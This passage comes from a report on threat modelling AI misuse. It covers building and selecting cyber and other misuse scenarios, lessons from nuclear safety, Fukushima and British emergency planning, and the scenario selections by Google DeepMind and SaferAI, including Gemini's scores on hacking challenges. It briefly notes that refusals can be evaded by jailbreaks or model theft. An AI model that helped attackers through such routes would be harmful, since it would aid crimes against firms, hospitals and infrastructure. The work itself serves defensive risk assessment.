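Both techniques depend on who takes part. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts thought useful estimates required knowledge of both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, but few people know both well. Jackson and colleagues also note that expert judgement is prone to bias and usually needs an experienced facilitator.

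Published catalogues can help assessors find scenarios they would not have thought of themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adapting MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Its entry on phishing, for instance, might lead an assessor to add personalised phishing by AI. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend specialised lists for fields such as finance, and suggestions from language models, which a person then sorts. But Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent of ATT&CK exists for harmful manipulation or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a long, tidy taxonomy may look complete when nobody has the data to show that it is.

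As with nuclear waste, there is no accepted test for when the list of scenarios is long enough. Jackson and colleagues found none even in cybersecurity, which has the best catalogues. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors decide, but require them to write down why they think they have looked far enough before moving to the next part of the taxonomy. The threat model still needs a residual category for scenarios that nobody listed.

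It also helps to record how each scenario got onto the list. Ziosi and colleagues recommend a risk register that includes the methods, scope and assumptions behind each entry and keeps a history of changes. Readers can then see, for example, whether nearly every scenario came from one workshop.

### What past incidents can and cannot add

Past incidents are an obvious source of scenarios because they are hard to dismiss as fanciful. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. However, many such databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that they may contain the most publicised events rather than the most likely or most harmful ones.

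Uneven reporting can greatly distort how common different crimes appear in an incident database. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 invoice frauds and 10 attacks on hospitals in a year. Firms are embarrassed by fraud and report only 1% of cases, while 90% of the hospital attacks become public. The database then contains 10 frauds and 9 hospital attacks, so the two crimes look about equally common, although fraud is 100 times as frequent.

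Even a complete set of reports would leave out much of what a misuse analyst needs. Jackson and colleagues note that reports often establish that something happened but not which tools or AI abilities were involved. Separating the AI's contribution from the criminal's own work is also hard. Trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI involvement, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of an incident's damage can also vary widely between sources.

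These faults matter less for listing scenarios than for estimating their frequency. One well-documented case is enough to show that a scenario is possible and belongs on the list. The absence of cases is weak evidence against a scenario, especially one that depends on abilities models have only recently acquired. A team can therefore use incident data to add scenarios but should be cautious about using it to remove them.

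### Two procedures designed for AI

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, developed an analysis with three dimensions: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion. In outline, it works as follows:

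1. Analysts describe where a model operates, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible.
2. They work out how a threat could arise from particular combinations of the three.
3. From these combinations they identify outcomes that nobody should accept, which become "red lines", and concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them, which become "yellow lines" and serve as early warnings.
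4. They test models and place each one in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk.
5. The zone determines the response. Green allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red requires the developer to suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

For the ransomware gang, the environment might be a model with internet access and software tools, the threat source a criminal group, and the enabling capability writing working malware. Including the environment is useful because Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on how people can access it and what it is connected to. But none of the three dimensions describes the victim. Attacks on a law firm and a hospital would share the same combination, so the analyst has to distinguish them when she defines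 the outcome.

The laboratory tested 18 models released by July 2025, and none crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone, and it said that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling. Test scores alone were not enough, because interpreting them requires a specific scenario. The laboratory also tested groups of AI agents that commit fraud together, but it did not assign this risk a zone because it could not assess the risk from a model's capability alone.

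For cyber threats, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February, describes seven components of threat modelling. The Forum does not number them as steps, but a team could work through them in this order:

1. Set out the stages of an attack, known as a kill chain, with the help of established frameworks such as ATT&CK.
2. State the assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the actors are, and which vulnerabilities are in scope.
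3. Identify the most severe outcomes from past attacks, expert surveys and workshops, then write detailed scenarios that give the actor, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages and the estimated impact.
4. Find the stages where AI would be necessary or a significant advantage, especially the bottlenecks that now hold attackers back. Teams can rehearse attacks in tabletop exercises to do this.
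5. Add real-world data on which targets, weaknesses and techniques matter most.
6. Consider linking each scenario to tests of the model's abilities.
7. Update the scenarios as new evidence about attackers and models comes in.

The Forum's procedure works in both directions, backward from outcomes and forward from what AI could contribute at bottlenecks. It describes what a finished scenario should contain in more detail than the Shanghai analysis does, but its starting point is narrower. Its examples of past attacks are the Morris Worm and NotPetya, which both spread across many computers. Like the severity criteria in safety frameworks, that starting point will probably leave out the ransomware gangs.

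The Frontier Model Forum also found that its members' frameworks mostly set thresholds for help to low-skilled actors and generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-funded attackers might use AI, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. A grid with a row for state agencies would have made this gap obvious, because most of that row would be empty.

The link to tests can go out of date quickly. The Forum's example of a suitable test was SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs software. Later the same month, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

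### How finely to describe a scenario

Neither procedure specifies how many steps a scenario should have. Murray and colleagues see several advantages in smaller steps. An expert can more easily estimate the chance that an employee opens an attachment than the chance that "the attack succeeds", which requires weighing many things at once. Smaller steps also show where a safeguard would help most and are easier to match with benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills.

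The main drawback of a detailed path is that it leaves out other paths to the same end. In the fault tree above, the gang had a 34% chance of getting into the network. An experienced investigator asked only whether the gang gets in might give a figure close to that, because she has seen break-ins of every kind. Suppose an analyst instead asks whether an employee opens the message (50%) and whether he then types in his password (40%). Both figures may be excellent, but their product, 20%, is too low an estimate of the gang's chance of getting in, because it covers only phishing.

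Splitting a scenario into detailed steps can also produce an estimate for an attack that nobody had in mind. If one expert imagines an email when estimating the first step, and another imagines a telephone call when estimating the second, multiplying their estimates gives a figure that applies to neither attack.

Murray and colleagues split each step until an expert can estimate it and it captures each way AI could help. They avoid steps that the attack could succeed without, steps that could fail only for a reason already counted, and steps whose result would send the attack down a different path. They stop splitting when picking out sub-steps would introduce more error than a single broad estimate, typically when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it does so.

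Extra steps also add parameters to the risk model. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and that any pair may be correlated. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. This is rarely justified for AI, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Treating the steps of a scenario as independent can greatly underestimate its probability. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak at cyberattacks. A gang has a 90% chance of success at each of two steps with a strong model and a 10% chance with a weak one. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the gang succeeds at both steps 81% of the time with the strong model and 1% with the weak one, for an average of 41%. With more steps of this kind, the estimate falls further below the true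 figure, even though the added detail makes the scenario look more precise.

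## Choosing between typical, severe and worst-case scenarios

A search like this can produce hundreds of scenarios, most of which could have mild or terrible outcomes. The team has to decide which scenarios to keep and how severe a version of each to analyse.

### Three versions of the same attack

Suppose a gang attacks a hospital with ransomware. In a typical scenario, one near the middle of its group of scenarios, the gang locks the office computers of a mid-sized hospital, and staff restore most files from backups within four days.

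A reasonable worst case is the most severe version of a scenario that planners still judge plausible enough to prepare for. In such a case, the gang might also destroy a large city hospital's backups during a flu wave and disrupt the hospital for six weeks.

A bounding scenario is at least as harmful as every other scenario in its group. Here the gang might break into a software supplier and, on one night, lock the computer systems of every hospital that uses the supplier's product, none of which has a working backup.

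| Version | Main use | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Estimating ordinary losses | Leaves out rare attacks that may cause much of the harm |
| Reasonable worst case | Designing safeguards and emergency plans | Depends on where somebody drew the line of plausibility |
| Bounding | Ruling out a whole group of scenarios | Overstates the harm and can make safeguards needlessly strict |

If a group's bounding (worst-case) scenario would cause tolerable harm, so would all the others, and the team can stop studying them. If it would be a disaster, the team still doesn't know how harmful the others would be. If even a typical scenario would cause intolerable harm, the group needs attention, but a mild result doesn't show how harmful the severe attacks would be. How much the choice of scenario changes an estimate of total risk depends on how the team has grouped its scenarios.

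The reasonable worst case is the hardest to define, because people disagree about what is reasonable. Definitions differ between nuclear safety, nuclear security and emergency planning.

### The design basis in nuclear safety

A design basis accident is one that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand without releasing more radiation than the regulator allows. The classic example for a water-cooled reactor is a sudden, complete break in the largest cooling pipe. To make the scenario more severe, designers also assume that the plant loses outside power at the same moment and that one important safety component fails. If the emergency cooling would still work, they expect it to cope with smaller breaks too.

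Analysts also study accidents beyond the design basis, such as the loss of all alternating-current power or several failures at once. For these they generally use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, because they want to know what would happen and what operators could do to limit the damage. Many regulators now require designers to plan for some of these accidents, which they call "design extension conditions".

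The big pipe break is close to a bounding scenario, since it is the worst case for how fast a reactor can lose water. Its serious weakness is that it isn't the worst case for how badly operators can misunderstand an accident. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost water far more slowly than it would have through a broken main pipe, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The *Reactor Safety Study* had concluded four years earlier that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large ones.

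A misuse scenario that is the worst case by one measure may not be the worst by another. For example, the attack that steals the most money may be easy to notice, while a smaller one goes undetected for months. Before treating a scenario as bounding, a team should say which quantity it bounds.

### A line drawn too low at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, it allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, roughly the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The company raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, the water reached about 14 to 15 metres around the main reactor buildings, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. It flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, cooling failed, and three reactor cores melted.

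TEPCO had received warnings. In 2002, a Japanese government committee concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. A 2008 calculation for TEPCO, based on this conclusion, gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Geologists were also studying sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869.

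These findings did not change which tsunamis the plant was prepared for, partly because of how TEPCO and its regulator decided what counted as evidence. The standard method for estimating tsunamis relied heavily on recorded earthquakes, and there was no record of one this large in that part of the trench. TEPCO's managers treated the 15.7-metre estimate as a trial calculation and asked Japan's civil engineering society to study the method further. Meanwhile, the company kept its existing defences, and the regulator did not make it change them. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

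The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked in 2008. Japanese courts acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence because the judges did not think the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami. The Supreme Court upheld the last of those acquittals in 2025. A company also could not rebuild its defences after every alarming calculation.

But TEPCO had options short of building a much higher seawall. It could have accepted 6.1 metres as the design basis and still asked what would happen if the water came higher. This would have shown that damage rises abruptly once water reaches the electrical equipment, which nuclear engineers call a cliff-edge effect. Putting some backup power on higher ground, or behind watertight doors, would have cost much less than a new seawall.

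In the hospital example, the cliff edge is probably the loss of the backups. A hospital with usable backups may recover in days, while one without them may need months, even if the two attacks begin the same way. A team that looks for cliff edges just beyond its reasonable worst case depends less on having set that case at exactly the right severity.

### Threat statements in nuclear security

Unlike tsunamis, attackers choose where to strike, so nuclear regulators plan for deliberate acts by first describing the adversary and then working out scenarios from that description. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, published its current guide to this work in 2021. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* distinguishes two kinds of description.

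A design basis threat describes the insiders or outsiders that a plant's operator must design and test protection against. It might include the number of attackers, their weapons, money and software, and whether an employee is helping them. The operator then works out how such people could attack and designs defences to stop them.

A representative threat statement has similar contents to a design basis threat but is usually less detailed, and it covers a category of sites instead of one. The regulator uses it to write standard security rules, for example for all users of a particular radioactive source, who can follow the rules without seeing the threat information. This approach saves work where an attack would do less harm. The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat where the consequences would be severe, and in some other cases, such as when a very capable group's intentions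 are unknown.

The EU Code describes an outside attacker with the equivalent of ten professionals and up to €1 million, which is much like a threat statement for AI developers. Like the IAEA's threat statements, this description is not a scenario in itself, because it covers who attacks but not what happens.

To write a design basis threat, officials start from a national assessment of all known threats and remove the adversaries who lack the ability or the will to cause unacceptable harm. The IAEA says officials should not remove an adversary because the plant's current defences would stop it, since the operator might later dismantle defences that the design basis threat no longer seems to require. They should also hesitate to remove a highly capable group merely because it seems to lack a motive. They should record the reason for every exclusion and review it if new information undermines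 it.

The officials then group the remaining adversaries into types. Each type must have a combination of attributes that could realistically occur, so the officials should not simply combine the most extreme attribute of each group. A gang might be reckless, an intelligence agency might have a large budget, and an angry engineer might know the control system, but an adversary with all three attributes may not exist.

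Politics and cost also affect where the line is drawn. Officials can assume a more capable adversary to allow for poor intelligence or threats that may grow, or a less capable one if protection would cost society too much. For a new plant, a government may plan for stronger attackers than current intelligence suggests, because strengthening a finished plant is expensive.

Above a certain level of attacker ability, responsibility for defence passes from the nuclear operator to the state. The American rule, 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, may come in several groups, and may have inside help. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the rule in 2007, it excluded a deliberate airliner crash, although hijackers had used airliners as weapons in 2001. The commission left active defence against such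 an attack to the military and other agencies, so it could exclude the attack without judging it implausible.

This division helps AI developers only if a government has agreed to cover the scenarios they leave out. A company may reasonably decide that it cannot defend its models against the best-funded intelligence agencies. But if it then drops those agencies from its scenarios and no one else studies them, no one is responsible for managing the risk.

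### The reasonable worst case in British emergency planning

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the main dangers to the country. The July 2026 edition covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, from floods to cyberattacks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Officials use the reasonable worst case to keep preparations proportionate.

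The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* excluded "highly implausible scenarios". An event can be unlikely without being implausible. For example, two rivers hardly ever flood in the same week as a national power cut, but nobody would be surprised to learn that they can.

The 2026 guide sets no minimum probability. Its lowest band covers everything with less than a 0.2% chance of happening within the period assessed, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Officials using an older method for the classified assessment excluded scenarios with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), although the percentage printed beside that figure does not match it. If the same floor applied today, the lowest band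 would run from 1 in 500 down to 1 in 100,000, a 200-fold range.

The older document also explains why every department must use the same kind of scenario. If one department submitted its worst flood and another its mildest cyberattack, the comparison would reflect their choice of scenarios more than the risks themselves. AI developers face the same problem when they compare cyber misuse with biological misuse.

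Britain's pandemic plans show the risk of relying on one severe scenario. Until 2023, the UK government's published National Risk Register based its reasonable worst case on an illness like influenza. According to the *National Risk Register* (2025), officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. The assumption was plausible, but Covid-19 often spread from people without symptoms, and the government ended up imposing long lockdowns. Planning for the scenario with the most expected deaths may not prepare a government for a disease that calls for a different response.

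The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) criticised this reliance on a single reasonable worst case and recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios, representative of the different risks. The government has since begun to include several varied scenarios when assessing a risk's impact. The current guide to the register still assumes that half the population falls ill in a pandemic, but adds that the true share could be higher or lower.

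For misuse, this supports keeping two or three severe scenarios that need different responses, instead of one that looks the worst. For example, a plan for ransomware in hospitals depends heavily on backups, which would not help patients whose records a gang had stolen and threatened to publish.

### Five criteria that pull in different directions

A rule about severity still doesn't determine which scenarios to keep. Analysts usually consider some combination of five criteria, as Google DeepMind and SaferAI did for cyber misuse:

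- prevalence, or how often this kind of attack happens;
- severity, or how much harm a successful attack does;
- plausibility, or whether this actor could really carry it out;
- expected uplift, or how much AI would add to the harm;
- difference from the scenarios already kept.

All five sound sensible, but they can lead to quite different selections. The next table uses invented figures for four cyber scenarios. To keep the example simple, AI changes the chance of success but not the number of attempts.

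| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang commits invoice fraud | 10,000 | 5% | 5.5% | $10,000 | $0.5 million |
| Gang attacks small firms with ransomware | 1,000 | 2% | 3% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| State agency sabotages a power company | 2 | 1% | 1.05% | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Amateur sabotages a power company | 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $5 million |

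Invoice fraud ranks first on prevalence, the state agency on severity, and the amateur on expected uplift, while ransomware ranks first on none of the three. An analyst who judged plausibility by the chance of success without AI would again rank invoice fraud first and would discard the amateur scenario, which contributes more added harm than the other three combined.

Choosing scenarios by prevalence favours crimes that have already happened, because analysts estimate prevalence from records of earlier attacks. A crime that only recent models have made possible will have an estimated prevalence close to zero. TEPCO's planners had a similar problem when they searched the historical record for a great earthquake off Fukushima and found none.

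Choosing by severity has the opposite fault, because it favours speculative scenarios. The more damage an attack would do, the fewer real examples there usually are, and the more the estimate rests on assumptions. Banks have seen many invoice frauds, so the first row of a real table could be fairly accurate. The last row depends almost entirely on the guess that AI raises the amateur's chance to 1 in 10,000. The added harm would be zero if AI made no difference, and about $50 million if it raised the chance to 1 in 1,000.

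Expected uplift avoids some of these problems because it measures what AI changes. But it gives a low score to harm that AI barely affects. In the table, it ranks invoice fraud last, even though this fraud costs $5 million a year without AI.

The last criterion, difference, can conflict with all the others. If a team keeps the five most severe scenarios, it may end up with five versions of an attack on the power grid. To avoid that, it has to pass over a high-scoring scenario for a lower-scoring one. The two power company scenarios in the table share a target, but a team would probably want both. A filter that stops an amateur who asks a model for step-by-step help may barely hinder a state agency, which has its own experts and may want the model only to speed up routine work.

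It seems better to choose the first criterion based on the purpose of the set, then choose scenarios that differ from one another, and record the reason for keeping or dropping each one. Adding up each scenario's scores on all the criteria would hide cases where a scenario scores well on one criterion and badly on another. It could also favour scenarios that are moderately good on every criterion, such as the ransomware attack.

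### Judging plausibility when AI changes the actor

Plausibility is the easiest of the five criteria to misuse, because it sounds like a property of the scenario alone but depends partly on the actor's present abilities. British officials estimate the likelihood of a malicious act from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. AI can change at least the attackers' capability. The UK government notes in its 2026 guide that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the barrier to entry.

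An analyst who rules out an amateur attacking a power company, on the grounds that "amateurs can't do that", has assumed the answer to the question the threat model is supposed to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum has published a more extreme category of scenario, in which a model allows low-skilled people to make chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could make.

A better method is to identify what stops the actor now. The amateur may not know how industrial control systems work, may lack the patience to search for a weakness, and may have no access to the company's internal network. A capable model could remove the first two obstacles. It might help with the third if the amateur can reach the network over the internet, but not if he would have to enter a guarded building. The scenario is implausible only if he would still fail at a necessary step with the model's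 help.

Judgements about motive need similar care, because a lack of known plots may reflect a lack of means more than a lack of ill will. People seldom plan seriously for something far beyond their ability, so if AI supplies the means, past evidence about intent becomes less reliable. The IAEA's caution about excluding capable groups for lack of a motive also applies to people who are not yet capable.

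Its warning about existing defences applies too. A team should not drop a scenario because its current model refuses to help. Someone may find a jailbreak or steal the model, and the company may later relax the refusal if none of its scenarios gives the reason for it.

The Frontier Model Forum says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that a catastrophic outcome can justify including a low-probability scenario. It also warns developers against becoming overly speculative, since they have little evidence about most routes to harm.

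In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) choose which risks to prepare for by considering which abilities AI could gain next. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence that models have the abilities involved. They want to anticipate risks even before those risks look likely, but they give priority to risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research. This approach relies on their assumption that AI will not make large, sudden jumps in ability without correspondingly large increases in computing power and research effort. If that assumption is wrong, they will have put off some risks that developers needed to prepare for sooner.

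To make this idea more concrete, a team can require three things for any scenario that no actor could carry out today: the steps, the obstacle that AI would remove, and a test result that would suggest a model can remove it. The amateur's attack on the power company could meet this standard, but "An AI-assisted attack destroys the economy" is too vague and belongs in the residual category until someone can explain how it would happen.

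### Whether worst cases distort priorities

Critics of worst-case analysis are right that it has no natural stopping point, because a team can always imagine a worse case. Planning for vivid disasters can also divert money and attention from preventing common crimes that do more harm every year. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. If a developer blocks all questions about industrial control systems to stop amateur attackers, it also blocks the engineers who protect those systems.

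Pessimistic assumptions also compound. Suppose an analyst builds a scenario from five independent assumptions and, to be careful, gives each one a value so bad that reality would match or exceed it only one time in ten. Each choice looks modest by itself, but the chance that all five are that bad together is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which is the old British floor. The analyst may have reached it without noticing. If a report then presents the scenario without its probability, readers may think it could easily happen next year.

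Defenders of severe scenarios can reply that safeguards exist mainly for unusual cases. Fukushima Daiichi went nearly every year of its operation without a dangerous tsunami, but a seawall designed for those years would have been useless in 2011. Nearly all of the amateur's attempts in the table also fail, so an analyst who studied only typical attempts would see no harm and no reason to protect the power company. Shah and colleagues add that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms in the real world before deciding how to prevent them.

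The reply shows that a developer needs severe scenarios to find out what a safeguard must withstand, but not that the most severe one should get the largest share of the budget. To decide how much to spend, the developer also needs to know how likely the scenario is and how much the safeguard would reduce the harm. A cheap measure against an unlikely disaster, such as putting a generator on higher ground, can still be worth more than an expensive measure against a common nuisance.

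Shah and colleagues ask threat modellers for both the most plausible routes to harm and the damage to expect from each. A team can provide this by keeping a typical and a severe version of each important scenario, with a rough probability for each version. One version is enough where the two are similar, as they may be for invoice fraud. The hospital scenario needs both, because a four-day disruption and a six-week one require different safeguards and put very different numbers of patients at risk.

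## Two published selections of cyber misuse scenarios

Two teams have published short lists of cyber misuse scenarios and described their selection methods in enough detail for a reader to check what they left out. Google DeepMind started with records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and ended with seven types of attack. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, started with 560 combinations of actor, target and method and ended with nine scenarios.

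### From 12,000 attempts to seven types of attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) aims to identify which parts of a cyberattack AI makes cheaper. Discovering an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has kept some attacks out of most criminals' reach. If a model can do much of that work, more people can afford the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Economists can't track every price, so they follow the cost of a basket of typical goods. The researchers wanted a similar basket of typical attacks, which they would update as attackers changed their habits.

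To fill the basket, they used three main sources: Google's records of how known government-backed hacking groups had used its Gemini models, detailed accounts of real break-ins from Mandiant (a security company that Google owns), and a database of major cyber incidents from an American think tank. They favoured attacks that are common, that can do serious damage, and that AI seems likely to make easier. Damage could mean lost money, disruption, a ruined reputation or the theft of sensitive data. They settled on seven types:

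- phishing;
- malware, which includes ransomware;
- denial of service, where the attacker floods a service with traffic until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, where the attacker secretly reads or alters messages between two parties;
- SQL injection, where the attacker enters database commands into a website to reach the data behind it;
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about;
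- cross-site scripting, where the attacker plants harmful code in a web page that other people visit.

Rodriguez and colleagues do not say how many types they considered or how they weighed the three criteria, so a reader cannot tell which attacks narrowly missed the list. The types also overlap. For example, the paper lists a 2024 ransomware attack on the lender loanDepot under phishing, but it would fit equally well under malware. The overlap matters little if the list only guides testing, but it means that nobody could add up risk estimates for each type without double-counting.

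### What Google's records miss

The twelve thousand attempts in the Gemini records include only the misuse that Google detected on its own models. According to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, the groups came from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the company did the research over the course of 2024, and it concentrated on government-backed hackers and organised influence campaigns. The records would not include a ransomware gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, or a spy who uses a rival company's chatbot or hides his identity well.

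An attempt is also much smaller than an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues give examples such as looking up a published software flaw, getting help with a malicious script and making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. One operation could involve dozens of these requests, and some requests probably never led to an operation.

The records also reflect what attackers did with the models of 2024. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that until January 2025 attackers used Gemini mostly to work more productively. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had found attackers using new AI-enabled malware in live operations, some of which changes its behaviour while running. A team that applied the same three criteria to the later evidence might have chosen different scenarios.

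The incident data from Mandiant and the think tank partly corrects for these biases, because it covers attacks whether or not the attacker used Gemini. But Mandiant learns about attacks largely by helping organisations recover from them and by monitoring its clients' networks, so it probably knows more about attacks on large companies than on small organisations. Together, the sources are good evidence that attackers want AI's help at every stage of an attack, but poor evidence of which crimes AI helps most often.

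### Finding the costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues used the seven-stage kill chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker researches the target, prepares tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness, installs software on the victim's system, controls it remotely, and carries out the attack's aim, such as stealing files.

The team first used Mandiant's data to list likely bottlenecks for the attack types. For phishing, these were gathering information about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim. To check the list, the team recruited ten Google employees who specialise in attacking systems to test their security. Each studied two of thirteen attacks. For every stage, the expert estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of average skill would need to repeat the attack without AI.

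Two experts independently made estimates for seven of the attacks, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. For the other six, a second expert commented on the first one's estimates. The team converted working days into money using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
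|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the system from a distance | 3 | 6% |
| Installing software | 2 | 3% |

These shares show why help with a bottleneck matters most. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of an attack's cost and AI cuts that stage's cost by a fraction *r*, the total cost falls by *s* × *r*. Halving the cost of preparing tools therefore saves 36% × 50%, or 18%, while making installation free saves only 3%.

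The bottlenecks also change as AI improves. If a model made preparing tools free, the total cost would fall to about 64% of the original. Exploiting a weakness would then average about 15% of the new total and delivery about 13%, so both would exceed the 10% that defines a bottleneck. A developer who kept testing only for the old bottlenecks would miss these new ones.

Thirteen attacks are a small sample, so a single one can greatly change the averages. Including the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached many organisations through a software supplier, raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

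The team also chose the thirteen for their exceptional impact. They include the WannaCry ransomware, NotPetya and Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Only these three also appear among the paper's examples of its seven types, and they illustrate only malware and zero-day attacks. The experts' estimates therefore provide little information about ordinary phishing or denial of service.

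Estimating costs for an imaginary Google expert makes the thirteen attacks comparable, but those estimates are a poor guide to what holds back an amateur. A weakness that takes the expert an afternoon to exploit might stop an amateur completely, which cannot be expressed as a share of the cost. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that each step succeeds, partly because "cost" has to combine time, money and knowledge. They accept that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift and regard the two approaches as complementary.

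### The first test, in early 2025

To test a model on the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs. In each, the model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. The challenges were not public, which reduced the risk that the model had seen them during training.

Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% in avoiding detection and 30% in developing malware, but only 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting weaknesses. It often failed long tasks because it made a small mistake in a command or kept trying slight variations of the same idea. The team judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

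That score is now out of date, as later models do much better on similar puzzles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives scores on another set, Cybench, of about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% for Claude 4.5, both released in 2025.

Rodriguez and colleagues reached a more lasting result by going through the attack stage by stage. They noticed that most cyber evaluations concentrated on exploiting weaknesses and neglected research, evasion and staying hidden inside a system. Their own coverage had a smaller gap, since they selected seven types of attack but left cross-site scripting out of both their list of bottlenecks and their chart of potential cost savings.

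### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI published its work in two papers in December 2025. Murray and colleagues describe the general method, and the cyber report applies it. Both papers take their options for actor, target and method from existing lists.

They take their actors from five tiers of cyber operation defined by RAND, an American research institute. Tier 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and tier 2 is one to three people with about $10,000. Tier 3 is roughly ten professionals with up to $1 million, which is almost identical to the outside attacker in the EU Code. Tier 4 covers leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and tier 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British lists of critical sectors, and the methods come from DeepMind's seven types.

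Murray and colleagues report 560 combinations but do not show the calculation. The American list, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, has 16 entries, and 5 × 16 × 7 = 560, so the figure fits the American list alone.

The researchers did not simply pick nine of these 560, however. For the cyber report, they first merged the sectors into four groups, based on how attackers could get in, what attackers would want, and what disruption would do:

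- financially attractive and data-rich targets (financial services, healthcare, commercial facilities and information technology);
- espionage and state-interest targets (the defence industry, government facilities and communications);
- critical infrastructure with many control systems (energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing);
- logistics and national mobility (transport and emergency services).

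With the help of cybersecurity experts, they also replaced DeepMind's methods with fuller descriptions of attacks. They then applied four rules. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations, kept only attacks where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped scenarios that closely resembled others. Nine remained:

| No. | Actor tier | What happens |
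|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | An amateur gets into a firm's email and changes a real invoice so that the payment goes to him |
| 2 | 2 | One to three criminals buy stolen passwords, copy an organisation's private data and threaten to publish it |
| 3 | 2 | One to three criminals use phishing to steal passwords from firms, then sell them to other criminals |
| 4 | 3 | A criminal group floods a bank or online company with traffic and may demand money to stop |
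| 5 | 3 | A gang breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through its website, steals its data and locks its files |
| 6 | 3 | A similar gang does the same to a large company |
| 7 | 4 | A state-level group cuts the power to tens of thousands of a regional electricity company's customers |
| 8 | 4 | A state-level group cuts the power to about a million customers of a much larger electricity company |
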